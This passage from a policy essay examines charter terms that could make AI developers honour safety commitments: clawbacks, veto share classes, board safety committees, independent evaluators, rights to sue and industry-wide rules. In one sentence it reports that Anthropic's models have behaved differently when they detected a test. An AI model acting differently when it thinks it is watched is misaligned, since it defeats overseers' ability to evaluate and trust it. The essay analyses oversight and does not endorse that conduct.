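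Late-vesting shares should have more effect. In the earlier example, a manager accepts the $0.3 billion delay only if she gives today's share price a weight of less than about 12% in her decision. If her shares vest over eight years instead of four, she has fewer to sell in any one year and cares less about today's price. She could avoid this restriction by borrowing against her shares or betting on a fall in their price, so her contract would have to forbid both. The company might also have to pay more to hire her.

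A company can also recover pay after something goes wrong, which is called a clawback. American exchanges have required clawbacks since 2023, but only of bonuses based on accounts that the company later corrects, so an accident doesn't trigger one. Boeing's chief executive lost his job after the 737 MAX crashes and still left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. British regulators are stricter with banks. Since 2015, banks have had to be able to recover senior staff's bonuses for at least seven years, including after serious failures of risk management.

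A clawback can make a manager take account of harm to outsiders, even if the amount she would forfeit is tiny compared with the harm. Suppose a manager owns 0.1% of the developer. The $1.5 billion delay costs shareholders $1 billion net, so she loses $1 million. The delay also makes a serious incident one percentage point less likely. If she would forfeit more than $100 million after an incident, the delay saves her more than $1 million on average, so she should accept it. One of Anthropic's founders, with a stake worth roughly $20 billion, would need about $1.3 billion at risk. However, a manager who could lose a fortune over an incident has a reason to conceal it, so somebody outside management should decide whether one has happened.

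The Long-Term Stock Exchange, which the SEC approved in 2019, tries to encourage patience through its listing rules. Its companies must publish policies on long-term strategy, executive pay, the board's role, relations with long-term investors, and the interests of groups such as employees and communities. The companies largely decide what the policies contain, so investors give up little. In 2021, the software companies Twilio and Asana became the first to list there, and both kept their New York Stock Exchange listings. Twilio's policies did not protect its management for long. Its founder's extra votes expired in June 2023, activist funds pressed for changes, and he resigned as chief executive in January 2024.

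An exchange could set stricter listing rules for AI developers, such as requiring a safety committee with real powers. But Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange compete for large listings, and a developer could choose whichever asked for less. The SEC must also approve exchange rules, and courts can overturn its approval. In December 2024, a federal appeals court struck down Nasdaq's disclosure rule on board diversity because it had too little to do with the purposes of securities law.

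### Setting money aside and reporting it

A developer could set its safety budget before the year's results are known. OpenAI promised to give safety work a fifth of its chips over four years, so outsiders could not tell in any given month whether it was behind. A stricter clause would reserve a share of each month's research computing for safety, perhaps 5%, and carry unused hours forward. Safety work would then grow as total research computing grew, but so would work on more capable models.

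The company could also set aside money for a pause, such as the 90-day delay that Sharma wants boards to plan for. Owners of American nuclear reactors must keep money for dismantling them in funds that they can't use to run the business, and a developer could pay its computing bills from a similar fund during a halt. Anthropic would need about $17 billion in such a fund. If the money earned 4% a year there instead of 10% in the business, investors would give up about $1 billion a year. Anthropic has enough cash to do without the fund now, but might not after a few years of spending.

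Loans can also be designed to allow for a pause. Rijo reported that Broadcom's $42 billion of notes cover Anthropic's chip rent at 9% interest, which compounds rather than being paid in cash. Anthropic would therefore not need cash for that interest during a pause, but six weeks of interest on the full amount would add about $440 million to the debt.

A company could meet part of a safety spending target by relabelling other work as safety. In China, companies could get a large tax cut if their research spending passed a threshold. Zhao Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, estimated that relabelled expenses made up about 24% of the research spending that companies reported. An AI developer could similarly count filters that it would have built for customers anyway. If developers relabelled at the same rate, about three-quarters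 of their reported safety spending would still be real. Relabelling would be harder if a committee independent of management decided which projects counted.

Audited reports would make it riskier for a company to relabel other work as safety work. The European Union already requires many large companies to report how much of their capital spending meets its environmental criteria, but it needed long technical rules to define those criteria. An AI developer could start with a few figures that an auditor can check, such as the computing power and staff assigned to named safety projects. It should also report how many days each model waited for safety tests, which the auditor would need access to release records to verify. These reports would cost investors little, though rivals might learn something about the company's plans from them.

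### Who can veto a weaker policy or a release

Managers can usually rewrite a safety framework without asking shareholders. A charter could require holders of a separate class of shares to approve any change that drops a test, relaxes a safeguard or raises the level of danger that triggers a safeguard. Anthropic has used a similar rule to protect its trust. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing allowed the trust's special share to become an ordinary one only if the trust and large majorities of several other shareholder classes agreed.

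Such a lock can last for decades at a listed company, but it works only if its holder is willing to enforce it. When the news agency Reuters listed in 1984, it gave a company run by independent trustees a special share that could outvote all other shareholders to protect the agency's independence. No other shareholder was supposed to own 15% or more. In 2008, the trustees made an exception for the Thomson family's holding company, which took about 53%, because they believed it would respect the agency's principles.

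If public shareholders held this class of shares, they would probably approve any change that raised profits. A trust with a duty to outsiders would be a better holder. A government could also hold it. Since 2025, the American government has held a "golden share" in US Steel that lets the president block moves such as transferring production abroad. But a president who wanted faster AI development could use the same power to approve weaker safeguards.

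Managers could also weaken the policy while claiming only to update it. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with looser descriptions in October 2024, and that SaferAI cut its rating of the policy from 2.2 to 1.9 within a week. The clause should therefore count any switch from a number to a judgement as a weakening. Anthropic's original policy also let the company revise its commitments if other developers did not match them, and a lock would have preserved that loophole. Investors would pay for outdated tests that the company could not drop quickly. To limit this, the charter could let a change take effect unless the class objected within 30 days.

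A veto over the policy doesn't stop managers from breaking it, so the charter could also create a safety committee that can halt a release, like the one at OpenAI's foundation. Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at AI start-ups. Delaware law already lets a special class of shares elect particular directors, and usually only that class can remove them without cause. A trust that held those shares could therefore choose committee members whom neither the chief executive nor a hostile bidder could dismiss.

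Boeing's experience suggests that a board safety committee isn't enough by itself. Boeing's board created an aerospace safety committee in 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes. In January 2024, a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. Directors who meet a few times a year may not hear about missing bolts or a test that engineers cut short.

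Managers could try to avoid a halt by calling a release a preview or limiting it to chosen customers. The charter should therefore require the committee's clearance before anyone outside the testing team, including the company's other staff, uses a new model. Investors would bear the loss of sales whenever the committee halted a safe model by mistake.

### An independent evaluator

The committee would need a source of information that management doesn't control. Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, argued that Anthropic is strong at writing rules and explaining its decisions but vulnerable in how it monitors itself. He noted that insiders at companies such as Enron and FTX knew about the problems long before outsiders did. At Anthropic, even insiders may not know about problems, because its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, its monitoring doesn't cover every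 use, and Claude writes most of its code. Gadinis therefore looks to an independent evaluator to make the company's promises credible.

Anthropic has started to set up independent evaluation. It gave a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, the kind of access its employees have, and said METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company they assess. It is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

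Anthropic can also end these arrangements. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also thought METR had too few staff, and quoted METR's statement that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarised a Reuters report that both companies had tried to control what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic acknowledged approving new evaluators' reports, and OpenAI said it made cuts to protect confidential information.

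A charter could do much to protect the evaluator's independence by giving it a five-year term, letting only the safety committee hire or dismiss it, and allowing the company to remove named kinds of secrets from a report but never its conclusions. Financial auditing offers a precedent. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work, which gave the firm a reason not to upset Enron's managers. Since 2002, American law has made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying a listed company's auditor, and has banned the auditor from selling the company many other services. An AI developer could still withhold data from the evaluator, so the charter should bar a release until the evaluator confirms that it received what it asked for. Investors would pay for the evaluator and risk a leak of valuable secrets.

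A trusted evaluator could also reduce short-termism by telling investors why a model is late. In the earlier example, investors treated half of a $0.3 billion shortfall as lasting, which cut the company's value by $1.5 billion. If the evaluator persuaded them to treat only a tenth as lasting, the value would fall by $0.3 billion. A manager would then accept the delay as long as today's share price made up less than 40% of the weight in her decision, rather than less than 12%. But the evaluator could not make shareholders want the delay that really would cost them $1.5 billion.

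### Giving outsiders a right to sue

People whom an AI model might harm can't sue a public benefit corporation's directors, so the company could sign a contract that lets someone else sue on their behalf, as OpenAI did with two attorneys general. Britain has a more general arrangement for community interest companies, which are businesses with a social purpose. A public regulator can sue in a company's name and appoint or remove its directors.

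State attorneys general can already sue developers without a special contract. According to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm*, in June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over the design and safety of ChatGPT. It accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, and OpenAI replied that it had put industry-leading protections in place. Florida sued over a product that people were already using, but a contract could let an attorney general go to court before anyone was hurt to stop a release that broke the company's own rules.

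The right to sue could be misused or go unused, depending on who holds it. An attorney general may lack the staff to judge a model, or may sue to win votes. A rival might sue to slow a competitor down. Elon Musk, who owns a competing developer, sued OpenAI and lost before a federal jury in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Limiting the right to one or two public bodies would spare investors most opportunistic lawsuits, but nobody would sue if those bodies lost interest.

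Business customers could also enforce some promises. Sharma suggested that companies buying AI should negotiate for notice when promised protections change and, where possible, the right to end the contract. Anthropic's biggest clients include banks, insurers and drugmakers, which have the lawyers to insist on such terms. But they would protect themselves first and might not object to dangers to other people.

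### How the terms support each other

Most of these terms do little alone. Suppose a developer has finished a dangerous model and a safety committee can halt it. For the halt to work, the committee must learn of the danger in time, its members must be willing to defy management, and the halt must stay in place despite the financial pressure that follows. The probabilities below are invented, and the calculation treats the three steps as independent.

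The committee learns of the danger in time in 30% of cases without an evaluator and in 90% of cases with an evaluator. Members order a halt 20% of the time if management can remove them and 80% of the time if their seats are secure. A halt lasts long enough 50% of the time if the company has set no money aside for it and 90% of the time if it has.

| Terms in force | Chance of stopping the dangerous release |
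|---|---|
| Power to halt, alone | 3% |
| Power to halt and money set aside | 5% |
| Power to halt and an evaluator | 9% |
| Power to halt and secure seats | 12% |
| Power to halt and all three supports | 65% |

Each of the three supports on its own would raise the chance by two, six or nine percentage points, while all three together would raise it by 62. A developer could therefore adopt a single term that sounds impressive and remain almost as dangerous as before.

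With all of these terms in place, the evaluator would send its report to the committee 30 days before the planned release. The committee would order a six-week halt and publish its reasons. The chief executive could not remove the members, and the class vote would stop him from rewriting the safety framework so that the model passed. The reserve would pay the computing bills, and executives' bonuses would not depend on the missed revenue target. If management released the model anyway, an attorney general could go to court.

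Publishing its reasons could help the committee keep the staff's support. *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, a Tech Policy Press article about the panel that reviews Meta's content decisions, argues that publishing full decisions also lets people criticise them and creates precedents.

### Entrenchment, share prices and vague promises

A committee that nobody can remove might make bad decisions for years. Fried and Reiter's criticism of Ben & Jerry's directors would also apply to the committee's members, who would control a business whose losses fall on other people. The best protection is to limit the committee's powers. It could delay a release but not dismiss the chief executive or set strategy, and each delay could lapse after six weeks unless members renewed it with new evidence. Members could serve one fixed term, and a court could remove them for misconduct. A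 sunset clause for the committee would be less useful, because the danger from the company's models may grow with time.

Investors would probably pay less for shares with these terms, but the difference could be small. If the committee ordered one delay a year that cost shareholders a net $1 billion, and investors required a 10% return, the company would be worth about $10 billion less, or 0.7% of a $1.5 trillion company. The loss would be much greater if a delay let a rival take a permanent lead. A company that adopts the terms before listing can warn buyers, who will pay less from the start, so the founders and early investors bear most of the cost. Adding the terms later would take value from people who bought shares without expecting them.

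Many existing promises are too vague or thin for any court to enforce. Stelling and colleagues gave the 12 safety frameworks they assessed a median score of 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Making a weak framework binding would protect very little. Judges are also reluctant to decide whether a model is "acceptably safe". They can more easily decide whether the committee received a report 30 days before release, or whether the person who overrode an objection recorded the reasons first, as Sharma recommends. Terms about procedure are therefore easier to enforce, though a company could follow every step and still make a reckless choice.

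These terms are legally safest at a public benefit corporation. Gadinis cited *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a July 2026 decision in which Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors of ordinary corporations must focus solely on shareholders' wealth. SpaceX, an ordinary corporation under Texas law, would have to change its legal form or find another legal basis for these terms.

### What common rules could add

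The hardest objection to answer is that a careful developer will lose ground to its rivals, and outsiders may be no safer if a reckless developer takes the lead. Anthropic may lose less than others because, as Gadinis notes, its business customers pay partly for trust and predictability. But its founders acknowledged in a letter to investors that holding back its most capable model had meant "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors".

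A safety rule that binds every developer reduces the cost of waiting as well as spreading it. Suppose a six-week delay costs a company $1.5 billion, of which $1.2 billion comes from customers switching to rivals. If every developer had to run the same tests before release, those customers would have no reason to switch, and the delay would cost only $0.3 billion. It would still save the company an expected $0.5 billion, so shareholders would now favour it. A charter can make a board accept a delay, but only a rule that also binds rivals can cut the cost this much.

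On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed a non-binding accord with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. These terms are close to those a charter would need, and they cover both listed developers and OpenAI.

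In December, the companies agreed that each would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. For board committees, the White House said only that companies "will aim" to have one meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

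The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". A company could hire an auditor by the deadline, give it little access and ignore its findings. At SpaceX, Musk's votes would decide who sat on the supposedly independent board committee. A listed company that falsely told investors it had met the deadlines could, however, face a securities fraud lawsuit.

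Full liability for harm to outsiders would make shareholders favour even the $1.5 billion delay, and it would also apply to rivals, which a company's charter cannot bind. Liability fails when a disaster causes more damage than the company can pay for, but a law can require companies to share the cost. In the United States, every reactor owner must contribute to a compensation pool of about $16 billion after a serious nuclear accident, whoever caused it. A similar pool would give each AI developer a financial reason to watch the others.

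Licensing would forbid a release until a regulator had approved the tests, so it would not depend on anyone proving harm afterwards. It would still bind a developer whose founder had sold their shares or whose trust had yielded to pressure. But a regulator may lack expertise and delegate the checks to the company, as American aviation regulators did with Boeing. An American licence requirement would also not stop foreign developers from releasing their models, at least outside the American market.

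Charter terms would still be useful with such a legal minimum in place. Regulators mostly write tests for dangers they already know about, while a committee inside the company could halt a model over something its engineers had just noticed. Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation could also require safeguards that no legislature has required.

A national minimum could lower standards if it replaced stronger state laws. Anthropic drafted a federal bill, which leaked in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, described it as a variation on a proposal called the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. If a federal law cancelled the incident reports that California and New York require, investors and the public would learn less about accidents unless the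 law replaced those reports with something at least as demanding.
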